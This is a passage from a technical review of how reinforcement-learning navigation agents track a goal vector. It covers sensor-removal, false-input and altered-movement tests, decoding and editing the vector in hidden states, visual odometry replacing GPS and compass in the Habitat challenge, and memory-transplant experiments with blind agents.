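Conversely, an agent can have a perfect goal vector and still get lost. The policy in *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) receives the goal's position in the robot's own frame. A baseline with a standard recurrent network looped between two dead ends and never arrived, while a version with a memory unit designed for spatial information reached the goal. A removal test should therefore measure the decoded vector as well as the number of arrivals.

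### False input

In this test the sensor stays on, but partway through an episode the experimenter starts shifting every reading, for example by 1 m. An agent that follows the readings stops when they reach zero, which happens 1 m from the true goal, or five times the usual success radius. An agent that relied entirely on a vector it had updated itself would stop at the true goal.

The shift has to begin after the agent has received some correct readings. If every reading from the first step on pointed to a spot 1 m from the goal, the readings would be the same as if the goal were at that spot, and no agent could detect the error.

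A network may also blend the two sources, as a Kalman filter does. Suppose it moves its estimate a quarter of the way from its own prediction towards each new reading. If the readings are shifted by 1 m, the first false reading moves its vector by 0.25 m, but after eight the vector is off by 0.90 m, and the agent stops nearly where a relaying agent would. A single false reading followed by correct ones therefore separates blending from relaying better than a lasting shift does. The vector in a relaying network jumps by 1 m and jumps back at the next step, while the vector in the blending network moves by 0.25 m and recovers gradually.

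The false-input test shows whether an agent uses the sensor or its own estimate when the two disagree. An agent that follows the false reading may still be able to update the goal vector itself. If the sensor was exact throughout training, relying on it completely was the best policy, and even a network with perfect path integration would have gained nothing by doing otherwise.

Drifting odometry is a milder version of the same test, in which small errors add up. *ERA* (2026) applies it to a system that searches for objects. At the highest noise level, the system's estimate of its own pose was off by an average of 0.96 m and 11.4° at the end of an episode, yet the system kept 95% of the success rate it had with exact poses. One likely reason is that a system looking for a chair can correct itself when the chair comes into view. A point-goal agent that trusted the same poses would usually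 stop well outside the 0.2 m limit. In *AVALON* (2026), which tests a robot on a single 12.81 m route, success fell from five out of five trials to three and then to one as the odometry noise rose. With so few trials, the drop to three could easily be chance, but the drop from five to one is less likely to be.

### Altered movement

Counting actions and sensing motion give the same answer as long as every action has its usual effect. To separate them, the experimenter turns off the goal sensor again and shortens each forward step from 0.25 m to 0.20 m. After eight steps the agent has moved 1.6 m, but a network that counts its actions calculates 2 m, so its goal vector is off by 0.4 m. A network that estimates its motion from camera images, or receives it from an egomotion sensor, can correct for the change. The goal sensor has to be off because otherwise every reading would contain the correct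 vector and a relaying network would pass.

Shortening the turns has a larger effect. If each turn is 8° instead of 10°, an agent that estimates it has turned 90° has turned only 72°, and its estimate of the position of a goal 3 m away is off by 0.94 m.

Collisions provide a natural version of this test. Wijmans and colleagues used a linear decoder on the memory of agents without cameras to determine, with 98% accuracy, whether the last action had caused a collision. The agents had no collision sensor, but they could infer a collision from an unusual change of position after a forward action. A network with this information could avoid counting a blocked step as a full one.

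*Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* applies both kinds of disturbance to a point-goal agent that receives fixed goal coordinates and odometry. Some tests corrupt the odometry, and others change the robot's speed, damping and response time. The combination is useful because corrupted odometry should harm an agent that relies on its odometry, while changed dynamics with accurate odometry should harm one that relies on the usual effects of its commands. However, this agent was also trained to predict the relative goal from its hidden state. Decoding the goal vector from that state would partly confirm that this training had worked, and would reveal less about what learning to navigate produces by itself.

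### Keeping the integration out of the decoder

A decoder, even a linear one, can perform the update that it is supposed to detect. Suppose a network holds the last vector, 3 m ahead and 2 m to the right, and also has a unit whose activity rises a little with every forward step. Even if the network never combines the two, a decoder trained on recordings made with the sensor off would learn to subtract 0.25 m per step from the held forward distance. It would then output an updated vector that exists nowhere in the network.

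The safeguard is to train the decoder with the sensor on and then apply it unchanged with the sensor off. While the sensor is on, the hidden state contains the current vector, so the decoder can read it directly and is unlikely to learn any subtraction. If the same decoder still gives 1 m ahead and 2 m to the right after the silent drive, the network has very probably done the subtraction.

But a frozen decoder can fail even when the network holds an updated vector, because the network might store that vector in different units from a relayed one. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*. They let a supervisor briefly take over a simulated drone, then measured how much information the drone's hidden state still contained after the drone regained control. They had fitted their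 decoders to uninterrupted flights, so a lower score on interrupted flights could mean either that the network had lost information or that it now stored the information differently. They therefore also calculated a score corrected for the shift between the two kinds of flight, and another from decoders fitted separately to each kind.

In a removal test, a refitted decoder may do the integration itself. If the frozen decoder succeeds, that is good evidence that the agent updates the vector. If only the refitted decoder succeeds, the experimenter first has to rule out simpler explanations by training other decoders on the last vector received, the elapsed time and the agent's actions.

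These baselines would do very well on a straight drive to the goal, because the last vector and the elapsed time are enough to work out the answer. On a detour, the order of the actions also matters. For example, two agents might lose their sensor readings when the goal is 3 m ahead and 2 m to the right. One drives forward eight steps and then makes nine right turns of 10°, which leaves the goal 2 m ahead and 1 m to the left. The other makes the nine turns first and then drives the eight steps, which leaves the goal 3 m directly to its left. Both have the same last vector, elapsed time and number of each action, so a decoder that receives only this information must give the same answer for both.

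A decoder with the ordered list of actions could still add them up and tell the two agents apart. But it would make errors if the experimenter had secretly changed the step length, so altering movement is also the best way to check whether a decoder has rebuilt the vector from a memory of past actions.

The human paths in the iSEE study were better suited to this than direct routes would have been. Dwivedi and colleagues encouraged the person steering to explore rooms completely, bump into things on purpose and revisit places, and the validation paths averaged 470 steps. They decoded distance from the start, and paths like these make that result harder to attribute to elapsed time or to a simple subtraction of goal distances.

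Test results also depend on whether the agent chooses its own path after the sensor is cut off. Conrad and colleagues compared interrupted and uninterrupted flights that began from the same conditions. When both networks received identical observations after the interruption, the difference between their hidden states kept shrinking. When each flew its own course, the difference shrank much less, because altered memory led to different actions, which led to different observations. It is therefore best to measure the vector itself by running the agent twice along one fixed path, with and without the sensor, and to let the agent choose its own path when testing how well it navigates.

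### Editing the vector

Even an updated vector might play no part in the agent's decisions. The direct check is to change it inside the network and watch where the agent goes. Suppose a linear decoder computes the goal vector from the hidden state h as Ah + b, where A is a matrix of weights and b a constant. To shift the decoded vector by an amount δ, the experimenter adds

Δh = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹δ

to the hidden state. This is the smallest change that has the desired effect on the decoder. With the goal sensor off, one could move the decoded goal from 2 m on the right to 2 m on the left. If the agent now bears left, and a random change of the same size doesn't make it do so, the network is using the vector.

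Most existing interventions are less specific than editing the goal vector. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Jin and Jia (2025) trained a recurrent agent on mazes. When they disturbed the dimensions of its activity that were most informative about its behaviour, it navigated much worse. Dwivedi and colleagues removed a unit by fixing its activity at its average value. An agent damaged in this way can get lost for many reasons, whereas an edit to the goal vector lets us predict one particular wrong route.

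Conrad and colleagues replaced the drone's whole memory, inserting the recurrent state from an interrupted flight into an uninterrupted one. The drone's physical situation and current observation stayed the same, and the collision rate rose by 4.6%. This suggests that the carried-over state affects what the drone does, but the test doesn't show which of the many things in that state was responsible.

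Their transplant included both the hidden state and the cell state, the two sets of activity that an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, carries between steps. An edit to the hidden state alone might fade because the cell state would still contain the old vector.

An edit can also test for updating. Suppose the experimenter shifts the decoded goal 1 m to the left, once, and the agent then turns left by 90°. If the network rotates the vector as the agent turns, the 1 m error should now be straight ahead, while in a held vector it would still be on the left. If the error disappears, the result is less clear, because the network may store the goal's fixed coordinates and the agent's position and recompute the vector from them at each step. Such a network would erase the edit even though it computes the vector properly, so the experimenter would have to edit the stored position or goal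 coordinates instead.

### When silence is unfamiliar

These tests are all hard to interpret, mainly because they put the agent in an unusual situation. An agent that received a valid goal reading at every step of training has never had to act without one. When the reading disappears, its hidden state may take on values that never occurred in training. The agent might then stop avoiding furniture, or turn in circles, for reasons unrelated to the goal vector. A failure after sudden removal therefore shows that the agent relied on the sensor, but not that it was incapable of updating. The poor benchmark results of agents that lost GPS and compass are ambiguous for the same reason.

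A success is much easier to interpret than a failure. If an agent that had never been without its sensor before the test still has the right vector after a long detour with the sensor off, and the safeguards are in place, it must already have been able to update the vector.

Sensor dropout, in which readings sometimes disappear during training, gets an agent used to missing readings. The closest recent example for a goal signal is Conrad and colleagues' drone, which receives the range and bearing of its destination for five steps, then goes without them for 40. At 1.5 m/s and 0.1 s per step, it flies 6 m in each gap, and it has to come within 0.5 m of the destination. With three other aircraft around, a policy without memory levelled off at about 10% success. The recurrent policy passed 75% at every stage of the training programme and went on to face ten other aircraft.

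The recurrent network may update its goal vector during the gaps, but it could also manage without adding up its movements. At every step, the drone receives its distances from the edges of the 20 m × 20 m flight area, which largely reveal its position. The network could work out where the destination lies within the area while the range and bearing are available, remember that location, and compare it with the drone's current position during the gap. It would still need to keep track of its heading. Because the drone receives the edge distances, the high decoding scores for its position (0.80 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect) may partly reflect relaying. The policy without memory was also at a disadvantage in dealing with traffic, because information about other aircraft arrived only intermittently, so the missing destination information may not account for the whole difference in success.

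Other recent work removes sensors but not the goal. *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026) reports that when cameras dropped out mid-run, success ranged from 0.74 for robots with two cameras to 0.92 for those with four. *MAMMOTH* (2026) describes an off-road policy meant to work with any available subset of its sensors. Both papers concern how well a robot perceives obstacles with fewer sensors, which is a separate ability from keeping track of a goal.

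*Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (2026) comes closer to comparing sudden removal with dropout training. It tests several small navigation policies with their cameras disabled from the start or after 2, 4 or 6 seconds. Two of the policies, based on standard image networks, were trained with camera and LiDAR dropout. Two with other architectures, one of them modelled on a connectome (a wiring diagram of a nervous system), were trained without it. Since training and architecture vary together, a difference between the two pairs could be due to either. A test for point-goal agents needs to compare two copies of the same network, one trained with goal dropout and one without, on the same silent paths.

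False readings raise the same issue, which *VLD* (2025) addresses during training. Its policy receives only the distance to the goal, which the simulator supplies in training and a separate network later estimates from images. The simulated distances include errors like the network's, so the policy has already encountered similar errors before the switch. Similarly, *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* includes agents retrained under varied dynamics. If retraining restores performance, the original agent probably failed because the conditions were unfamiliar. If it doesn't, the altered task may be harder.

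Dropout training can create the ability it is supposed to reveal. If an agent learns to correct its goal vector during 40-step gaps, this shows that the architecture can learn to do so, but not whether the original agent already could. *Acting from Belief, Looking When Needed* (2026) goes further and builds the updating in. Its agent uses executed actions to carry an estimate of the spatial state forward and new observations to correct it, and the training histories include steps without observations. An agent that receives its goal only once, at the start, has had to act without new goal input for nearly all of its training.

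A possible compromise is to train with one-step gaps and test with long ones. In a one-step gap, a held vector is off by at most 0.25 m or 10°, so the agent gets used to the silent input with little pressure to learn updating. If it then tracked the goal accurately through a silent detour of 40 steps, dropout training would probably not explain most of that ability.

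## What happened when trained agents lost GPS and compass

In 2020 the organisers of the Habitat challenge, an annual contest for point-goal agents, removed the GPS-and-compass sensor to make the task more realistic, since a real robot can't get an exact position from GPS indoors. The change was also a removal test on the best agents of the time. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* (Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) reports that their success rate fell from 99.6% of episodes to 0.3%.

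This is less informative than it looks. The organisers had also added noise to the colour and depth images and to the agent's movements, so a 30° turn could end at a noticeably different angle, and they had stopped agents from sliding along walls. The 0.3% comes from a single leaderboard entry by the Habitat team, and Zhao and colleagues don't say whether the team had retrained that agent to work without the sensor. *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck* lists the same scores for a baseline with the standard DD-PPO design, but this doesn't show whether the agent was retrained either. The agent ended 6.9 m from the goal on average and had a Soft-SPL of 3.8%, so it made almost no progress. If it had trained only with the sensor, the unfamiliar input alone might explain that.

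### Noise or the missing sensor?

Restoring the GPS and compass while keeping the noise helps separate the causes. When Partsey and colleagues did this, their agent succeeded in 99.8% of validation episodes. Its SPL was only 80%, but even a planner with the full floor plan got no more than 84%, because noisy movements push agents off the shortest path and into obstacles.

Datta, Maksymets and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents*, also ran the opposite test, with exact movement but no GPS and compass sensor. They also tried replacing the sensor with dead reckoning, which looks up and sums the nominal effect of each action, and with a visual odometry network. The table gives the success rates, all measured with noise-free cameras and a success radius of 0.2 m.

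| Source of the agent's position | Exact movement | Noisy movement |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator's sensor | 94.8% | 92.4% |
| None | 9.9% | 2.8% |
| Dead reckoning | 31.1% | 2.3% |
| Visual odometry | 53.5% | 6.0% |

When movement was exact, performance fell by 85 percentage points without the sensor. Adding noise while keeping the sensor lowered it by only about two points, once the policy (the network that chooses the actions) had been retrained for the noise. Unfamiliar input can't explain the 9.9%, because Datta and colleagues trained that agent without the sensor. That training lasted at most 60 million steps, which is short for this field, but the agent that Wijmans and colleagues trained without a position sensor for 2.5 billion steps didn't do much better.

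The agent without position information mostly failed at the end of its route. Its Soft-SPL was 0.73, compared with 0.87 for the agent with the sensor, so it typically closed about three-quarters of the distance or more. It stopped an average of 1.6 m from the goal. This agent received the fixed goal coordinates, camera images and its own previous action, so it was in condition 4. After a few turns, an agent can no longer tell which way to go from the fixed coordinates alone. One that still gets this close is probably computing at least a rough goal vector, though the layout of the buildings may help by leaving it few places to go.

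With dead reckoning, collisions alone brought success down from 95% to 31%, since nothing else makes the look-up table wrong when movement is exact. In the million image pairs that Zhao and colleagues later collected under noisy movement, about 11% of actions involved a collision. Visual odometry, which can detect when a forward step didn't move the agent, did much better, but at this early stage it also failed almost completely once movement was noisy.

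### Replacing the sensor with visual odometry

The repair that eventually worked has three steps, which the robot repeats after every action:

1. An odometry network receives the camera images from before and after the action and estimates how far the agent moved and turned.
2. Ordinary code uses this estimate to correct the previous goal vector. The calculation is the step-by-step update given earlier, with estimates in place of the true movement and turn.
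3. The policy receives the corrected vector through the same input that used to carry the sensor's goal vector.

The first goal vector is exact, because the task supplies it, but errors accumulate from then on.

The odometry network and the policy can be trained separately. The odometry network learns from pairs of images labelled with the true movement from the simulator, and needs far less data than the policy. Datta and colleagues used 72,000 pairs. They then froze a policy trained with exact movement and retrained only the odometry network for noisy movement. Soft-SPL rose from 0.28 to 0.49, though success was still only 5.8%.

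Zhao and colleagues took a policy trained with perfect position readings and replaced those readings with odometry. With their first odometry network that used both colour and depth, the policy succeeded in 61% of validation episodes. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units during training, raised this to 68%. Training a separate network for each of the three movements raised it to 75%, because a forward step and a turn produce very different distributions of motion. Success also improved with a rule that if two images imply a left turn of 30°, the same images in reverse order should imply a right turn of 30°. Adding coarser depth readings and a view of the scene from above brought success to 81%, compared with 97% for the same policy with true positions.

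The system reached 69.8% on the challenge's test episodes without any change to the policy. Fine-tuning the policy on the estimated vectors added only 1.9 points, so the policy needed very little adjustment to work with them.

Partsey and colleagues gave the odometry network the action as an input, added mirror-image versions of the training pairs, and averaged several estimates for each step. They also used a larger network and increased the training set from 500,000 pairs to five million. Validation success rose from 64% to 96%. In the 2021 challenge, their agent reached 94% success and 74% SPL, again with a policy trained on perfect position readings.

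In this arrangement, the robot as a whole is in condition 4 but its policy is in condition 1, because the odometry network and the formula compute and update the goal vector and the policy only receives it. Near-perfect navigation without GPS and compass is therefore not evidence that the policy itself computes a goal vector.

### How the policy responds to drift

Partsey and colleagues used one policy with the same weights in all these comparisons, so the differences in success come from the accuracy of the vector it received. The policy's success rate was 64% with the weakest odometry network, which misjudged each step by an average of 2.65 cm (summed over the three axes) and 0.57°. It was 88% with a network whose errors were about half as large, 96% with the best network, and 99.8% with true positions.

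This is close to the false-input test. The policy had a depth camera and a recurrent memory, so in principle it could have detected that the supplied vector didn't match its movement and corrected for the drift. If it had done this well, the quality of the odometry would have mattered little. It mattered a great deal, so the policy evidently relied on its input. As with any false-input test, this doesn't show that the policy couldn't track the goal.

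Soft-SPL rose only from 72.6% with the weakest odometry to 76.4% with the best, and true positions gave 77.0%. With an inaccurate goal vector, the agent therefore seems to reach roughly the right place but stop at the wrong spot, which would happen if it stops where its drifting estimate of the goal vector reaches zero.

Datta and colleagues give this explanation for their own agent, which stopped 0.96 m from the goal on average, compared with 0.39 m for the agent with true positions. They plot one run in which the estimated path drifts away from the real one and the agent stops too early, at the edge of the success zone. But one run is only an illustration, and the results tables give the true distance to the goal at the stop without the distance that the odometry indicated. Recording both distances would show whether the supplied vector triggers the stop. If it does, the indicated distance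 in the failed episodes would be close to zero while the true distance was not.

Tests on a real robot suggest the same thing. Partsey and colleagues put their agent on a LoCoBot, a low-cost wheeled robot, without adapting it to the real world, and ran three routes three times each. The robot covered 92% of the distance on average, but only one of the nine runs ended within the 0.36 m success radius, and seven ended within 0.70 m. The robot stopped an average of 0.36 m from the goal on the shortest route, which was about 5 m, and 0.61 m and 0.75 m from it on the two routes of just over 8 m. Accumulating drift would produce this pattern, though nine runs are too few to rule out chance or something peculiar to one of the rooms.

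Changing the buildings separates the two parts of the system more clearly. When Partsey and colleagues moved their agent from the Gibson scans to the larger Matterport3D ones, success fell from 99.8% to 94.4% with true positions and from 96.0% to 79.4% with odometry. After they fine-tuned the odometry network on the new buildings, success with odometry rose to 85.6%.

Drift also makes the supplied vector differ from the true one, which allows a decoding test that is impossible with an exact sensor. One could train a decoder while the policy receives exact vectors, then apply it unchanged to episodes with drift. If the decoder's output followed the supplied vector, the policy would be relaying its input. If the output were consistently closer to the true vector, the policy would be using its images or memory to correct that input. The odometry studies evaluated navigation scores and did not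 make this comparison.

### Moving the tracking into the network

Other agents do more of the tracking in the network that chooses the actions. Datta and colleagues trained a policy to navigate and also to predict the current goal vector from its hidden state. This is like training a decoder, except that the training also changes the hidden state to make the vector easier to decode. At test time, with exact movement but no position sensor, the agent succeeded in 19.2% of episodes, about twice as often as an agent trained without this extra objective. Training the agent to predict its egomotion instead gave 9.0%, no improvement over training without an extra objective.

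The 19.2% is still far below the 53.5% of the agent with a separate odometry network. Either the predicted vector was inaccurate, or it was accurate and the policy used it poorly. Measuring the accuracy of the predictions could show which, since the navigation scores are consistent with both.

In *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck*, a recurrent network receives depth images, the previous action and the fixed goal coordinates. The network is also trained to predict the agent's position and heading relative to the start. A formula calculates the goal vector from these predictions, and the vector goes into the last part of the network, which chooses the action. Without this input, the agent did not learn to stop reliably.

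The network in this agent has to integrate its path, because no sensor reports its position at test time. Ordinary code does the subtraction and rotation that turn position and heading into a goal vector, and the agent apparently needed that help. So a network whose hidden state contains g, p and θ won't necessarily combine them into d, or use d to decide when to stop.

The agent also had limited access to its true position during training. The network was penalized for how much of this information it used, and at test time random numbers replaced it. With exact movement and noise-free depth images, the complete system succeeded in 75% of episodes, against 11% for a baseline without the additions. Most of the gain came from the objectives for predicting position and movement. Agents trained without them still had a good Soft-SPL, so they too could approach the goal but not stop at it. With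 noisy images and movement, success was 27% on validation episodes and 16% on the challenge's test set, well below what later systems achieved with separate odometry.

Agents tended to stop at the edge of the success zone, where even a slight tracking error causes a failure. Rewarding agents more for stopping nearer the centre reduced the average final distance to the goal from 0.76 m to 0.73 m with exact movement. An agent with a nearly correct vector may therefore miss partly because it has learnt to stop too early, and not only because of drift.

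### Policies without external localization in 2025

Separate localization was still common in 2025. *LoGoPlanner* (Peng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes most learned navigation methods as dependent on visual odometry or SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), which builds a map while tracking the robot's position in it. Its own system takes colour and depth images and the goal's fixed coordinates, and plans a short path for the robot to follow without a separate localization module. It learnt from more than 200,000 simulated trajectories instead of by trial and error.

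LoGoPlanner uses a sequence of past images where the earlier agents use a recurrent hidden state. It processes the images with VGGT, a network pretrained to reconstruct 3D scenes and camera positions from several views. Peng and colleagues retrained part of VGGT with depth data so that it gives estimates in metres. Separate outputs use the resulting features to predict the robot's pose and the current goal vector, and the training data supply the correct values for both. The planner receives the features behind these predictions, rather than the predicted numbers, along with the fixed goal coordinates. It is therefore in condition 4, and any goal vector it uses must come from inside the network.

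In simulated homes, LoGoPlanner succeeded in 57.3% of episodes. ViPlanner, an earlier system that plans from a single image, succeeded in 45.0% even with perfect localization from the simulator. Peng and colleagues present this 27.3% relative improvement as evidence that their implicit localization works, but the improvement can't come from localization alone, since no estimate of the robot's position can be better than the true one. Localization errors also had little effect on ViPlanner, whose success rose only from 44.0% to 45.0% when perfect positions replaced its SLAM estimates. Most of LoGoPlanner's advantage probably comes from perceiving obstacles better, with the help of earlier images.

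The ablations support this reading. Without any of the extra training objectives, the agent already succeeded in 49.5% of home episodes. Training it to predict egomotion raised this to 51.3%, and adding goal vector prediction raised it to 52.4%. Also training it to reconstruct the surrounding scene gave the largest gain, to 57.3%.

Planning error, which Peng and colleagues define as the distance between the end of the planned path and the goal, is better evidence about the goal. In homes it averaged 0.55 m for the full system and 1.48 m for a version whose network interprets each image separately and so has little basis for estimating movement. The planner has to express its path relative to the robot's current position, so ending a path near the goal late in an episode requires something equivalent to a goal vector. This is much easier early in an episode, when the fixed coordinates are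 still nearly correct, so an average over all steps may make the system look better than it is. Plotting planning error against the distance already travelled would show how well the network keeps the vector up to date.

LoGoPlanner also ran on three real robots without odometry or SLAM. It succeeded in 17 of 20 runs on a wheeled robot in an office, 14 of 20 on a four-legged robot in a home and 10 of 20 on a humanoid in an industrial setting. The comparison system, ViPlanner, succeeded in 10, 9 and 0 runs, respectively. These results show that LoGoPlanner can reach coordinates without an external position estimate, but not how it represents the goal along the way.

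Peng and colleagues do not report decoding a goal vector from the planner or editing one inside it. Decoding one from the features that enter the planner would partly confirm that the goal-prediction training had worked. The version without extra objectives would be a better subject because its navigation training does not explicitly require a goal vector, although its image network had already learnt to estimate camera positions. An edit would be unusually easy to interpret because the planner outputs a path in metres. If shifting the internal vector 1 m to the left moved the end of the planned path about 1 m to the left, while the images and the fixed coordinates stayed the same, the planner would be using a goal vector that it had computed itself.

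## Blind agents that receive the goal and their own position separately

In 2023, Wijmans and colleagues removed the camera and kept the position sensor. They wanted to find out whether a network that learns to navigate also learns to map its surroundings, and agents with a camera could have navigated well in other ways, such as by following landmarks. Their agents, which they call blind, detect walls only by colliding with them.

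The network receives the fixed goal coordinates, the agent's position and its heading as separate numbers, which is condition 2. Any current goal vector in its memory would therefore be computed. Wijmans and colleagues decoded collisions, maps and past positions from the memory but not the goal vector, so their evidence about it is indirect.

The network is an LSTM with three layers of 512 units. Wijmans and colleagues trained it for about 2 billion steps in 483 scanned buildings, with noise-free movement, and tested it in 18 others. The 1,008 test episodes covered distances of 1.2 to 30 m, and the shortest route was always at least 10% longer than the straight line. The agent could take up to 2,000 actions per episode instead of the usual 500. It succeeded in 95.1% of episodes, with an SPL of 62.9%. An agent with a depth camera, taken from an earlier study and trained on a larger set of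 buildings, had about the same success rate (94.0%) but a higher SPL (83.0%).

An agent can achieve a high success rate here without a map. Wijmans and colleagues compared their trained agent with the Bug algorithm, which heads straight for the goal and, when it hits a wall, follows the wall until it reaches the other side. They gave one version of the algorithm an oracle that chose the better direction, left or right, at each wall. This version always reached the goal, so an accurate goal direction and a rule for following walls are enough when an oracle chooses the turns. Its SPL was only 46%, however. The trained agent had no oracle and still took much shorter routes.

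### Position instead of egomotion

Wijmans and colleagues describe their agents as sensing only egomotion, and compare them to blind mole rats, which track their location by path integration. But the network receives the egomotion readings already added up. To get the goal vector, it has to subtract its position from the goal's and rotate the result, but it doesn't have to integrate its path.

Another of their experiments helps to show that the network must combine these inputs somehow. They trained agents in a single building, with the same coordinate system in every episode. These agents reached an SPL of 99% in that building but never succeeded in a new one, because they had memorised the shortest paths. Such an agent can learn the right action for each combination of position and goal without working out a direction. The main agents can't navigate unseen buildings that way, because the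 same coordinates refer to a different place in every episode. Their actions must therefore depend on at least a rough goal direction.

Decoding the goal vector would be a more direct test, and it would be more informative here than in condition 1. If a linear decoder could recover from the memory how many metres ahead the goal is, the network would have done some of the multiplication in the formula. The test would still need an untrained baseline, because an LSTM multiplies signals together even when its weights are random. But relaying g, p and θ more clearly would not help a linear decoder much, so if the decoder did better on the trained network than on the untrained one, the difference would be hard to explain without a computed vector.

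The collision result does show computation across steps. To detect a collision, the network has to recover egomotion from successive positions, the reverse of path integration. The linear decoder detected collisions with 98% accuracy from all 3,072 numbers in the LSTM's memory, and with 96% accuracy from only the ten most useful. When Wijmans and colleagues plotted those ten, they found four clusters: collisions, free forward steps, left turns, and right turns. The network could tell turns from forward steps using the previous action, which is one of its inputs, but it needs memory to tell a collision from a free step.

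### The stopping cue

The network also receives a number that the main description of its inputs leaves out:

min(|g − p|, 0.5)

This is the distance to the goal in metres, capped at 0.5, so it changes only when the agent is within half a metre of the goal. Wijmans and colleagues added it because their agents did not otherwise learn to stop reliably. They give no success rate for agents without it.

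The cue is the length of the goal vector, so over the last half metre ordinary code subtracts the agent's position from the goal's, and the network only has to pass on the resulting distance. The network must still compute the direction to the goal.

It's odd that the network needed this help. To decide whether to stop, it only had to subtract p from g and check whether the result was short, and subtraction is easy for a neural network. It could ignore its heading, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. Precision may have been the difficulty, because the coordinates can be tens of metres and the success radius is 0.2 m. Or the network may have had an accurate vector but too few chances to learn how to use it, since an agent early in training seldom happens to stop in the right place and earn the reward.

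Either way, the 95.1% success rate is weaker evidence for an accurate goal vector than it appears. The agent only has to come within 0.5 m of the goal without the cue's help, and that area is about six times as large as the success zone. From there it can find the goal by moving and checking whether the cue's value has dropped.

Other agents that received fixed goal coordinates had similar trouble. The one in *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck* did not learn to stop reliably until a formula calculated the goal vector for it. The closest follow-up from 2025, *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, uses a wheeled robot with a camera and depth sensors. The robot's network receives the fixed goal coordinates and two estimates of its position relative to the start, one from its wheels and one from a laser scanner.

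In its default set-up, the robot clears the network's memory when it estimates it is within 2 m of the goal. It then starts a new episode from where it stands and redefines the goal coordinates to match. Without this reset, the success rate fell from 100% to 40%, in tests of no more than 20 runs each. The researchers say the reset helps with the last metre and keeps the robot from stopping too early.

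At the moment of the reset, the new fixed coordinates are the goal vector. If the agent in the earlier example, whose goal was at (4, 3), reset its episode at (2, 0) with a heading of 90°, its new goal would be (3, −2), or 3 m ahead and 2 m to the right. Ordinary code therefore does the subtraction and rotation just before the robot needs them most. The reset may also help by clearing old memories and any disagreement between the two position estimates. The robot depends on good position readings near the goal. When the researchers replaced the laser-based estimate with one from camera images, it succeeded in 6 of 14 runs instead of all 14, and they attribute the failures to imprecise stopping.

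### What the blind agent uses its memory for

To measure how much memory the blind agent needs, Wijmans and colleagues limited it to the last k observations. At every step they cleared the network's memory and rebuilt it from those observations alone. With k = 1, success was close to zero. Performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000 observations, over which the agent walks 89 m on average.

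They conclude that the agent remembers a long stretch of the episode. However, it doesn't need that history to compute the goal vector, because even with k = 1 the observation contains the goal and the agent's position and heading. The agent's failure therefore can't come from missing information about where the goal is.

The agent lacks information about obstacles. If an agent without memory walks into a wall and doesn't move, its next observation is the same as the last one, so the network outputs the same action probabilities again. The agent can't tell that it has hit anything, because that requires comparing two positions. A longer memory lets it follow a wall, and a much longer one could keep it from trying the same dead end twice.

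Near-zero success is still surprisingly low. The hand-coded goal follower of Savva and colleagues also has no memory, yet it reached 12% of its goals in Matterport3D, the collection of scans that includes the blind agent's test buildings. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but a network that calculated a good goal vector from one observation and walked along it should have succeeded sometimes.

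One likely reason for the failure is that k = 1 puts the network in situations it never met in training. During training, its memory was empty only at the start of an episode, when its position and heading were zero. With k = 1, its memory is empty at every step, even 10 m from the start. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they also trained agents with a fixed memory limit from the beginning. These agents did better than those whose memory was cut after training, but even with a limit of 256 steps, the largest that was practical to train, they did not match agents with unlimited memory. Another possibility is that the network needs several steps to compute the goal vector, even though it receives all the inputs at once. Clearing its memory at every step would then interrupt the calculation.

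The wheeled robot needed much less memory than the blind agent. It succeeded in 85% of runs when the researchers cleared its memory every 30 seconds, and in 75% when they cleared it every 3 seconds, which is about nine steps at three decisions per second. The comparison isn't exact, because each reset also gave the robot a fresh goal vector. But the robot could see obstacles and the blind agent could not, so the result fits the explanation that the blind agent uses its long memory mostly to deal with obstacles.

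### Transplanting the memory

The best-known experiment in the 2023 study transfers one agent's memory to another. A blind agent first navigates from a start S to a target T. Wijmans and colleagues then copy its final memory into a second agent of the same design, place that agent at S, and have it navigate to T. They train the second agent separately to use such memories, and this training does not affect the first agent.

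The second agent achieved an SPL of 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. This 22-point difference overstates the value of the memory because the second agent attempted only the episodes in which the first had reached T. Excluding the first agent's failures, which count as zero, would raise its SPL to about 66%.

Two controls give a fairer comparison. In one, the second agent started with an empty memory. In the other, it received the memory of an untrained, randomly initialized LSTM that Wijmans and colleagues had moved along the first agent's path. The two controls performed about equally well, and the agent did better with the trained memory, by 13 points of SPL and 4 points of success. So the useful content of the memory comes from training, and moving an untrained network along the same path isn't enough to produce it.

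That content must be knowledge of the route or the building. It can't be the goal vector, because the second agent receives g, p and θ at every step and can compute the goal vector as well as the first agent could. The first agent's last goal vector would even be harmful, because its length at T is almost zero and a second agent that relied on it would stop at S.

The paths support this. Wijmans and colleagues marked the first agent's detours by hand in 216 episodes and found at least one in 62% of the episodes. A typical detour took 101 steps and covered about 8 m. With the trained memory, the second agent skipped much more of these detours than either control did. It also left the first agent's path, for instance to cut across a room instead of going round the sides. In episodes where the first agent had been inefficient, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 m from the nearest point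 of the first agent's path. The transplant worked equally well for the return trip from T to S, where the average separation was 0.55 m.

Jin and Jia's maze agent shows a similar effect without a second agent. When it reaches the goal, they return it to the start without resetting its hidden state. Its path gets shorter over repeated attempts, and by the last one it comes close to the shortest route, even in unfamiliar mazes. The agent sees only the 3 × 3 squares around it and receives no goal coordinates, so its memory has to include some information about the goal's location as well as the route, whereas the blind agent is given the goal and only has to remember the route.

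### Past positions and maps

Wijmans and colleagues also trained decoders to predict the blind agent's earlier positions in the episode, relative to its current position. For its position 100 steps earlier, the average error was 1.0 m, compared with 3.2 m for decoders that received a memory from a different episode.

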